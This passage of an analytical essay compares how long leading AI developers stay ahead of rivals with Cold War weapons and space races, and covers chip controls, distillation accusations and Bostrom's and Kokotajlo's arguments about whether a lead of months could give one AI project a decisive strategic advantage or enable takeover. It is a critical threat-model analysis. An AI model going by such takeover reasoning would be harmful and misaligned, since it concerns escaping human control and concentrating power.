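| MIRV | In service | 60 | Accurate guidance |
| Fission bomb | First test | 49 | A late start, then uranium and plutonium |
| Fusion bomb | First two-stage test | 37 | The two-stage idea |
| GPT-4 | Higher ECI score (Claude 3 Opus) | 12 | Probably computing power and a late start |
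| Person in orbit | Orbital flight | 10 | A rocket safe enough to carry a person |
| GPT-3 | Better model trained (Gopher) | 7 | Seeing the value of a very large model |
| Closed models, as matched by open-weight ones in 2026 | Similar results on most serious tests | 4 to 7 | Computing power |
| o1-preview | Higher ECI score (DeepSeek-R1) | 4 | Training with the new method |
| Satellite | In orbit | 4 | The government's choice of rocket |
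| ICBM | In service | 4 | Government priorities |
| Six leading models, 2025 to 2026 | Higher ECI score by another company | 0.5 to 3.4 | Finishing the next model |
| Person in space | Any flight into space | 1 | One extra test flight |

The longest AI lag in the table is GPT-4's, at twelve months. That is a quarter of the lag for the fission bomb, a third of that for the fusion bomb and a fifth of that for MIRVs. The other AI lags run from two weeks to seven months, and the lags for the satellite, the ICBM and the first person in space fall in the same range. A good explanation of the short AI gaps should therefore also apply to these rocket milestones, but not to the bombs or MIRVs.

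### Hardware that rivals could buy

The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb within three months of the first test, but then needed almost four years to make the plutonium, which no country would have sold it. The idea of MIRVs was public from 1967, but Soviet missiles lacked the instruments and onboard computers needed to make it work. The rocket races differed because both countries were already building large rockets to carry their bombs.

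An AI developer mainly needs chips, which it can order from the same manufacturers as its rivals or rent from a cloud company. Its main limit is therefore money, and the leading American companies have plenty. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the data centres that American technology companies are now building are together a larger effort than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks.

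Chinese developers provide a test of how much hardware matters, because American export controls restrict which chips they can buy. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Leading American companies have been overtaking one another after about two months, while the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail by four to seven months. So a roughly tenfold shortage of computing power is associated with an extra lag of only two to five months. This comparison is crude, because Chinese developers may have saved time by training on the answers of American models, and the shortage might have delayed them more otherwise.

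A company can also have enough chips to train a model but too few to serve every customer. Moonshot's Kimi K3, presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight language model. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new users within days because it could not serve them all. The White House claimed that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which export controls restrict, and had used more of these chips in Thailand. If that is true, the controls failed to keep the chips from Moonshot, and its short lag is poor evidence of what a developer could do without them.

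### Ideas that did not stay secret

Buying hardware would not have shortened some of the long lags, because the follower had to think of something that the leader kept secret. The Soviet Union was ahead in fusion fuel while it still lacked the two-stage idea, and public-key encryption needed no special equipment.

AI developers find it hard to keep ideas to themselves. Epoch AI lists several ways ideas spread, including gossip between researchers, staff changing employers and outsiders reconstructing methods from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Reasoning models spread at a similar speed. Rivals were publishing related research before OpenAI released o1-preview, and some needed much less computing power than OpenAI.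 Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 needed a tenth as much as o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative.

Researchers who change jobs can take general know-how with them. They move in both directions, but the richest companies can pay the most. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Job changes can help explain why American companies stay close to one another, but they explain less about DeepSeek or Moonshot, which probably attract few people from the leading American laboratories.

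Meta's recent history suggests that hiring can help a company catch up. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought it was too early to judge the results of Meta's "big hiring spree" for its new laboratory. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among AI developers, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. But Meta could also afford far more chips than most followers, so it is unclear how much of its recovery came from the new staff.

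The leader's success also shows rivals that a project is worth attempting. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners broke soon after the first runner did. DeepMind had the staff and computers to build a model like GPT-3, but did so only after OpenAI had shown that it was worth doing. This demonstration effect was at least as strong in some of the slow races, however. Hiroshima led Stalin to make the bomb his highest priority, but he still waited four years for one. A demonstration can prompt a rival to start, but the rival's existing knowledge and equipment determine how soon it finishes. The demonstration effect therefore helps explain DeepMind's seven-month lag behind GPT-3 only in combination with the computers and engineers DeepMind already had.

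### Projects already under way

Even a rival that fully understood a new model on release day would need to train its own. Epoch AI considers three months a plausible length for that training, and working out what to copy would take additional time. Five of the six most recent leads in the table were shorter than three months, lasting 14 to 84 days. The companies that ended them had almost certainly begun their own models before the leader's release. Shepard was able to fly 23 days after Gagarin for the same reason. Parallel work therefore explains the shortest gaps better than copying does.

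Having so many competing companies might be enough to explain the short gaps. Bostrom's endnote on the number of competitors, which assumes normally distributed finishing times, offers a way to check this. Suppose the times are independent and have a standard deviation of s.

With two projects, the difference between their times is also normal, with a standard deviation of s√2. Its average size, ignoring sign, is 2s/√π, or about 1.13s. With three projects, the expected time between the first and the last is 3s/√π. The distribution is symmetrical, so the middle project finishes halfway between them on average, and the expected gap between first and second is half that time, about 0.85s. A computer can work out the gaps for more projects.

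| Projects | Expected gap between first and second | Gap in months if s is 12 months | Value of s that gives a two-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13s | 13.5 | 1.8 months |
| 3 | 0.85s | 10.2 | 2.4 months |
| 5 | 0.67s | 8.0 | 3.0 months |
| 10 | 0.54s | 6.4 | 3.7 months |

If the spread of finishing times, s, stayed at 12 months, it would take more than a hundred million projects to bring the expected gap down to two months. More rivals alone therefore cannot explain gaps of weeks. The spread must also be smaller, about two to four months.

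The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much of the shortening since the Cold War could come from extra competitors. Bostrom's six lags average about 26 months, which implies a spread of 23 months in a race between two projects. With five projects and the same spread, the expected gap would be 15 months. For the gap to fall from 15 months to two, the spread would also have to shrink to about an eighth of that size.

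Five is a reasonable count of the leading AI developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all outscored a rival's leading model since 2025 and Meta has recently ranked third. The exact number makes little difference to the conclusion.

Much of the smaller spread is probably due to correlation between AI developers' finishing times, which Bostrom's model leaves out. The companies use similar chips, read the same papers and hire from the same pool of people, so a shortage or a discovery affects all of them. If each pair of finishing times has a correlation of ρ, the expected gap shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With five developers and a 12-month standard deviation, a correlation of 0.94 would reduce the gap from eight months to two. The leading companies could therefore reach a capability within weeks of each other even if forecasts of when it would arrive were wrong by a year.

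### Small steps and early releases

A new AI model usually improves only slightly on the last one, so a rival needs only a small improvement to overtake it. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 took first place on the ECI from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, according to ProPakistani. In a race to build an atomic bomb, a country whose bomb almost works still has no usable weapon.

But small steps do not by themselves make a follower faster, because it can be just as late at each one. The Soviet Union started its first reactor 48 months after the United States did and tested its first bomb 49 months after the first American test, so measuring the gap at the reactor instead of the bomb would have changed it by only one month.

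On a gradual scale, however, a rival can match or nearly match the leader by a different method. The Soviet Sloika came close to the power of the strongest American fission bomb after nine months without using a two-stage design, which the Soviet Union did not test for another two years. In AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched o1-preview after six weeks, although it was not a reasoning model. Some of the shortest AI gaps therefore come from measuring overall results rather than a particular technique. A narrower test can give a different result. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compared models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and found that DeepSeek-R1, released four months after o1-preview, had not actually caught up with it.

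Commercial pressure also shortened the AI gaps, because a company earns nothing from a model it keeps to itself. GCHQ had no customers waiting for public-key encryption and could keep it secret for decades, but OpenAI kept GPT-4 private for only seven months after training it. Once a model is on sale, competitors know what is possible and can study its answers.

Faster releases do not always shorten the measured gap. If the leader and the follower each cut two months of testing, the time between their releases stays the same. The gap shortens when a company that has just lost first place hurries out a nearly finished model. OpenAI outscored Google's Gemini 3 Pro after 23 days and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 14. Both cases would fit this pattern, but OpenAI may have planned the release dates in advance.

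### Distillation

Many American officials and companies blame the short Chinese lag on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The term originally meant training a "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to possible answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that developers now usually collect a stronger model's written answers and train their own model to predict them. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the dispute is about using a competitor's model without permission.

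An AI developer can train its own model directly on the answers of a rival's model. The closest Cold War equivalent was analysing the fallout from a rival's bomb, which could reveal what the bomb contained, but nobody could build a bomb from it.

Soon after R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI, in a letter to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. OpenAI wrote that Chinese developers were reaching its models through third-party routers and had moved from copying written reasoning to more elaborate methods that combine generated data, large-scale cleaning and further training.

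Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June, it made a larger accusation against Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank on technology competition, lists at least 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. These are Anthropic's own counts, and SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified them.

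The broadest claim comes from NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), which names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1. DeepSeek therefore could not have used GPT-5 to train the original R1, though it could have used newer models for later updates sold under the same names.

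The Chinese government rejects the accusations. The commerce ministry called them a pretext for "industrial monopoly", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, and the foreign ministry credited Chinese progress to self-reliance. The companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment on the September advisory, and AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not immediately responded.

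One Moonshot employee did answer an earlier accusation, made by the White House in July, that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that the employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new model in a record 15 days. Other critics quoted in the article objected that a model's output has no copyright.

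Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from scratch out of Fable's answers, but they do not rule out a smaller contribution. Anthropic first released Fable 5 in early June, about five weeks before K3, and a developer can add new examples late in training. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher because of the timing. The agencies claim that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Fable data for K3. Both could be right if Moonshot collected the data too late to make much difference.

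There is some direct evidence that K3 learned from Claude's writing. Users noticed that it sometimes called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. Lambert explains that a model trained to predict Claude's answers can pick up this habit. The habit suggests that Claude's text was in K3's training data, but it doesn't show how many months that saved.

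Epoch AI thinks distillation could cut the computing power needed for broadly similar results several-fold, though it calls the evidence patchy. That would narrow a tenfold shortage of computing power without closing it. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into four smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the largest scored 62.1% on a set of difficult science questions and the smallest scored 33.8%, compared with 71.5% for R1. A distilled model therefore keeps much of the original's ability if it is large enough, but loses more as it gets smaller.

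The amount of data matters too. Epoch AI notes that a developer can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. That is about 7,700 tokens for each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have yielded a little over 1 billion tokens, and Moonshot's 3.4 million about 26 billion. By this rough estimate, the exchanges Anthropic reported could have helped MiniMax and Moonshot substantially, but DeepSeek only a little. DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies' models or through accounts that Anthropic did not find.

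Several close observers of the field think distillation gets too much credit. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that it gives a new reasoning model a very useful start but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Lambert explains that the developer must then generate and filter more examples and put the model through extensive reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error. These later steps now contribute more of the final performance than they used to, so Lambert expects distillation to matter less. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from.

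The timing of the Chinese catch-up doesn't settle whether distillation was its main cause. Chinese models trailed American ones by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 that November, according to SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's index. The smallest of these gaps came before most of the distillation campaigns that the security agencies date, several of which began in mid-2025 or later. This is some evidence against distillation as the main cause. But the agencies say that DeepSeek's campaign started in late 2024, and SCSP puts Kimi K3 only five points behind Fable 5. SCSP concludes that benchmark scores cannot show how much Chinese developers gained from their own progress and how much from distillation.

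American companies have also trained on rivals' outputs, including those of a Chinese model. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* mentions that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's outputs to train xAI's models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the start-up Thinking Machines generated early training data for its Inkling model with other models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

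Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a rival's model, is a plausible reason why Chinese developers trail by only months despite having far fewer chips. It is a poor explanation for the gaps of two to twelve weeks between leading American companies, because a company would need longer than that to collect the answers, train a new model and surpass the original.

### What could make the gaps longer

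Governments and companies can reverse some of these causes. Chip controls are the most direct way to lengthen China's lag, and Epoch AI expects that controls and slow domestic chip production will keep the gap from narrowing much over the next two or three years. It quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai saying that the gap may be widening. The controls would not lengthen the lag between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which is the kind of lag Bostrom measured, between a leader and its nearest rival.

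The uranium race shows that controlling supply can delay a rival without stopping it. The shortage delayed the first Soviet reactor by perhaps a year, and then the Soviet Union found new supplies. Chinese developers can similarly smuggle chips, rent them abroad or wait for domestic manufacturers to improve. But chips become outdated, and a developer needs more of them for each larger model, so chip controls that still work in five years could delay a rival longer than the single uranium shortage did.

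American companies can also make distillation harder. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing such information in April 2026. Chinese developers can get around these defences by using resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide who is asking, or by buying logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts. MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

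Even if the defences worked, the extra lag might not last. Interconnected predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies such as Moonshot most, because large technology firms like ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data. Open-weight models are also becoming good enough for rivals to train on their outputs, and no American company can switch off a model that a rival has already downloaded.

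Secrecy would affect more rivals at once. If a company kept its best model for internal use, rivals would have no public demonstration to learn from and no answers to distil. The company would also give up the revenue from selling the model, which is hard to do while competitors are selling models that are nearly as good. Secrecy would not stop projects already under way, so it would lengthen the lag mainly when the leader had an idea that its rivals had not thought of. OpenAI did not have that kind of lead with o1, since it had many published results to build on and several rivals were doing similar work.

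The number of serious competitors could also fall, for example if some companies could no longer afford the chips. In Bostrom's model, going from five projects to two would lengthen a two-month gap to about three and a half months if the spread in finishing times stayed the same. A change in that spread could affect the gap more. Epoch AI expects companies with the best models and the most chips to increasingly use them to speed up their own research, though in April 2026 it judged the benefit perhaps noticeable but not decisive. If one company benefited much more than the others, their finishing times would no longer move together, and the gap could widen even if every company kept the same share of the chips.

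## How much a lead of months could still be worth

A lead of a few months can still be a large advantage if the leader improves fast enough in that time. In 2026 the leading AI companies were about two months apart, and the best open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on most serious tests. The value of those gaps depends on how fast AI improves and whether they stay the same length when progress speeds up.

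### Bostrom's twelve-month takeoff

Bostrom imagines a twelve-month takeoff. The leading project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, after which the AI system contributes more to its own improvement than people do. It takes three more months to reach strong superintelligence. Its nearest rival is six months behind, so the rival is still three months short of the crossover when the leader finishes. Bostrom thinks the leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage and could disable the rival.

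With a two-month lead, however, the rival is in month ten when the leader finishes, already a month past the crossover. In general, the leader finishes before the rival reaches the crossover only if its lead is longer than the final stage, which runs from the crossover to the end of the takeoff. Here that stage lasts 12 − 9 = 3 months. If it took three weeks, a one-month lead would be enough to finish before the rival reached the crossover, however long the earlier stage lasted.

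A rival can still be far behind after it passes the crossover, the point at which a system contributes as much to its own improvement as people do. In Bostrom's model in *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion*, people at first double a system's capability every 18 months. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 18 months of the crossover. If x is capability as a multiple of its level at the crossover, and t is months since then, his equations give x = 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18)). The table uses this formula to compare a leader with a rival that follows the same path a fixed time later.

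| Lead | Leader's advantage while people do the work | Leader's advantage when it reaches 1,000 times its crossover level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4% | 40 times |
| 2 months | 8% | 81 times |
| 4 months | 17% | 168 times |
| 6 months | 26% | 261 times |

The last column is extreme because capability in this model becomes infinite after 18 months. Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration and expects physical limits to slow growth before then. But it shows why he cared so much about the crossover, because a two-month lead means 8% more capability before it and 81 times as much after it.

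*Superintelligence 6*, another instalment of the online reading group, objects that Bostrom never estimates where the crossover lies or how fast the effort behind AI will grow. It points out that effort on technology projects increases all the time, yet none of them has taken over the world. The objection also applies to the twelve-month example. If Bostrom had put the crossover in month three, the dividing line would be nine months, and his six-month lead would be too short.

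### Kokotajlo's comparison with the Industrial Revolution

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a gradual takeoff. He started from Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. On that assumption, he gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world.

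He rated the military strength of countries on the Elo scale, which chess players use and on which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country was at least 400 points ahead of the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships made those steamships obsolete about a decade later. A country 30 years ahead of everyone else could therefore have conquered them. If progress is 10 times as fast, a lead of 3 years is worth as much as 30 years were then. If it is 100 times as fast, a lead of just under four months is enough.

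Kokotajlo also explained how a project could hold such a lead. A project that keeps its own inventions secret can still use everything that others publish, so it can stay ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. He expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the pace of research, and he cited the Soviet lag on the atomic bomb as evidence that a lead can survive spying. He also thought that investors, a parent company or a government could support a project for about five years without making it sell its inventions.

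That lag is poor evidence that secrets can be kept, because the design leaked within months, while producing the plutonium took years. Kokotajlo himself raised a counterexample. He recalled that England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise. He argued that secrets leak far more from a whole economy than from one AI project. That is plausible, but AI companies have found it hard to keep their ideas from one another for even a year.

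His arithmetic is also wrong. In his scenario the lead narrows to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times six months is 5 to 50 years. For a six-month lead to be worth 30 years, progress must be 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. A four-month lead would require 90 times, and a two-month lead 180 times, which is well above his maximum of 100. So even if the rest of his argument were right, the usual gap between leading companies in 2026 would be too short.

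### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused the number of secret ideas a leader holds with the number of years it is ahead. Suppose a leader has 300 secret ideas and its rival finds 100 a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If both then work ten times as fast, the rival finds 1,000 a year, and the leader's 300 secret ideas put it only 0.3 years ahead. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000. Kokotajlo concluded that this would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

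How much a lead shrinks depends on how much of the leader's progress is its own. In one analogy, two projects that keep all their ideas secret are like identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and both projects share the other 90%, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the time between them becomes much shorter.

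Bostrom's example is like the cars without the wind, because the rival stays exactly six months behind. That makes sense if each project relies mainly on its own AI system after the crossover. If both relied mainly on published research, the rival would get through each stage faster than the leader had, and the lead would shrink.

One reader replied that the mistake affected only the time margins, not the essay's main claim. Kokotajlo agreed that a gradual takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage, but he thought the corrected argument led to nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely progress is spread among projects, the harder it is for any of them to stay far ahead. He was right to consider the mistake serious, because his original argument needed the leader to keep its lead for several years.

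Another reader asked whether a decisive advantage depends on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, and Kokotajlo said it might. If so, a shorter lead in time by itself neither weakens nor strengthens the leader, who still has the same 300 secret ideas. Those ideas are equal to three years of progress at the old speed, but Kokotajlo's argument needed 30 years of progress.

A third reply is more favorable to the leader. Stealing secrets depends on people changing jobs, gaining trust and passing on what they know, and these may not speed up as much as AI research does. A leader could then build up more ideas before its rivals got hold of them. Kokotajlo thought much the same in 2019. He predicted that a decisive advantage was probably more likely in an AI takeoff than in earlier periods of fast growth, but he did not know whether slow leaks would be enough to offset the shrinkage.

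Readers also questioned whether one number can describe a lead. If each field has easy discoveries that researchers use up first, progress comes in bursts, and different projects may lead in different fields. Consistent with this, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each beat the other on a different hacking test.

The value of a lead also depends on who holds it. Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and win a war, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could gain control of the government through lobbying and activism. He guessed that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a company a decisive advantage.

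### Present lags measured in progress

For AI models, scores on the ECI can stand in for Kokotajlo's count of ideas. The four-month lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models in early 2026 corresponds to a gap of 8 points. That is about the difference between GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The lag Epoch AI found is shorter than that partly because its rule for ties is generous.

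The leading companies are much closer to one another. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a two-month lead is worth 2.3 points. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives similar evidence from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on Arena's Elo scale. A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, far below the 90% that Kokotajlo associated with conquest. Anthropic's best model led DeepSeek's by 79 points, so it should win about 61% of votes between the two. These votes measure users' preferences rather than military power, but they show how little separates the models for ordinary users.

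If progress sped up and the leads stayed the same length, the gaps would become much larger.

| Lead | ECI points at 14 a year | At three times that rate | At ten times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 7 | 23 |
| 4 months | 5 | 14 | 47 |
| 6 months | 7 | 21 | 70 |

At ten times the present rate of progress, a two-month lead would be worth 23 points, nearly as much as the 24 points separating GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out 29 months apart. But when most progress is public, leads might shrink in proportion to the speed-up, and the gaps in points would then match those in the first column.

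In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how a takeoff might proceed if companies had AI systems better than any human coder by March 2027. For each milestone, they judged how much AI would speed up software research and how long people would take to reach the next milestone without AI's help. They assumed no increase in computing power for training.

| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of research | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
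|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 |
| AI researcher vastly better than any human | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 |
| Superintelligence in every field | April 2028 | 2,000 times | |

The milestones are four or five months apart, so a rival four months behind would be about one milestone behind. That lag would equal about 4 years of human research at the start and 19 years one milestone later. The forecast is very uncertain, with an 80% range for the last milestone that runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they relied heavily on intuition, and they published a replacement model in December 2025.

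### Whether AI research is stretching leads yet

A lead is more likely to grow if the leader's AI system does much of the research and rivals can't use that system. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports several measurements Anthropic has published of how much its Claude models help. The lines of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

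Producing more code does not speed up research by the same amount. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become the bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, the steps that stay slow limit the speed of the whole process. If writing code takes half of a project's time, making that step instant only doubles the project's speed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic thinks it is on a path where efficiency keeps rising but people still decide the direction of research.

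Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself, with no additional researchers or chips. Better AI makes research more productive, the research improves the algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. They estimate the strength of this loop by multiplying three numbers:

- Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, so they take the return on research to be ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
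- The gain in research effort from one additional ECI point is unknown. Call it r.
- When algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), the ECI rises by about 6.5 points.

The acceleration sustains itself if 1 × r × 6.5 is greater than 1, so each ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. If productivity has risen fourfold since then, each point raised it by 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean about 4% per point.

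Their conclusion depends heavily on the numbers they choose. Besides the threefold estimate of algorithmic progress, they list a newer one of tenfold a year. Changing only that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, below their 9%. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. "Not yet, but perhaps not far off" is a fair reading, especially since Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing.

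A loop too weak to sustain itself can still help the leader. At 9% per point, a company 2.3 points ahead would get about 22% more from its researchers than its rival would, and a company 8 points ahead would get about twice as much. These figures are probably too high, for the same reason as the fourfold estimate. The rival gets the same help when it reaches the same level, so the lead in time stays the same. It may get some of that help sooner by paying to use the leader's model. To lengthen its lead in time, the leader would need an advantage that the rival does not later get, such as more chips.

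Chips may matter more as AI takes over more of the research, because testing ideas still requires computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. If experiments are the bottleneck, a company whose AI is better at research would gain little without more chips than its rivals, but with both it could pull further ahead.

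They also expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing programs run faster. These gains can run out quickly, since a program already running at half its maximum efficiency can only double its speed. AI research could therefore produce a spurt that extends a lead for a while before rivals catch up. It could also speed up progress in coding and mathematics but not in messier work.

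This matters for Bostrom's question because world domination requires more than a technical lead. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power if AI progress accelerates. But the leader would still need time to turn its better system into money, weapons or political control. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs for 49 months but had too few of them to get much from it. A two-month lead in AI would be decisive only if the system could also shorten the time needed to turn that lead into power.
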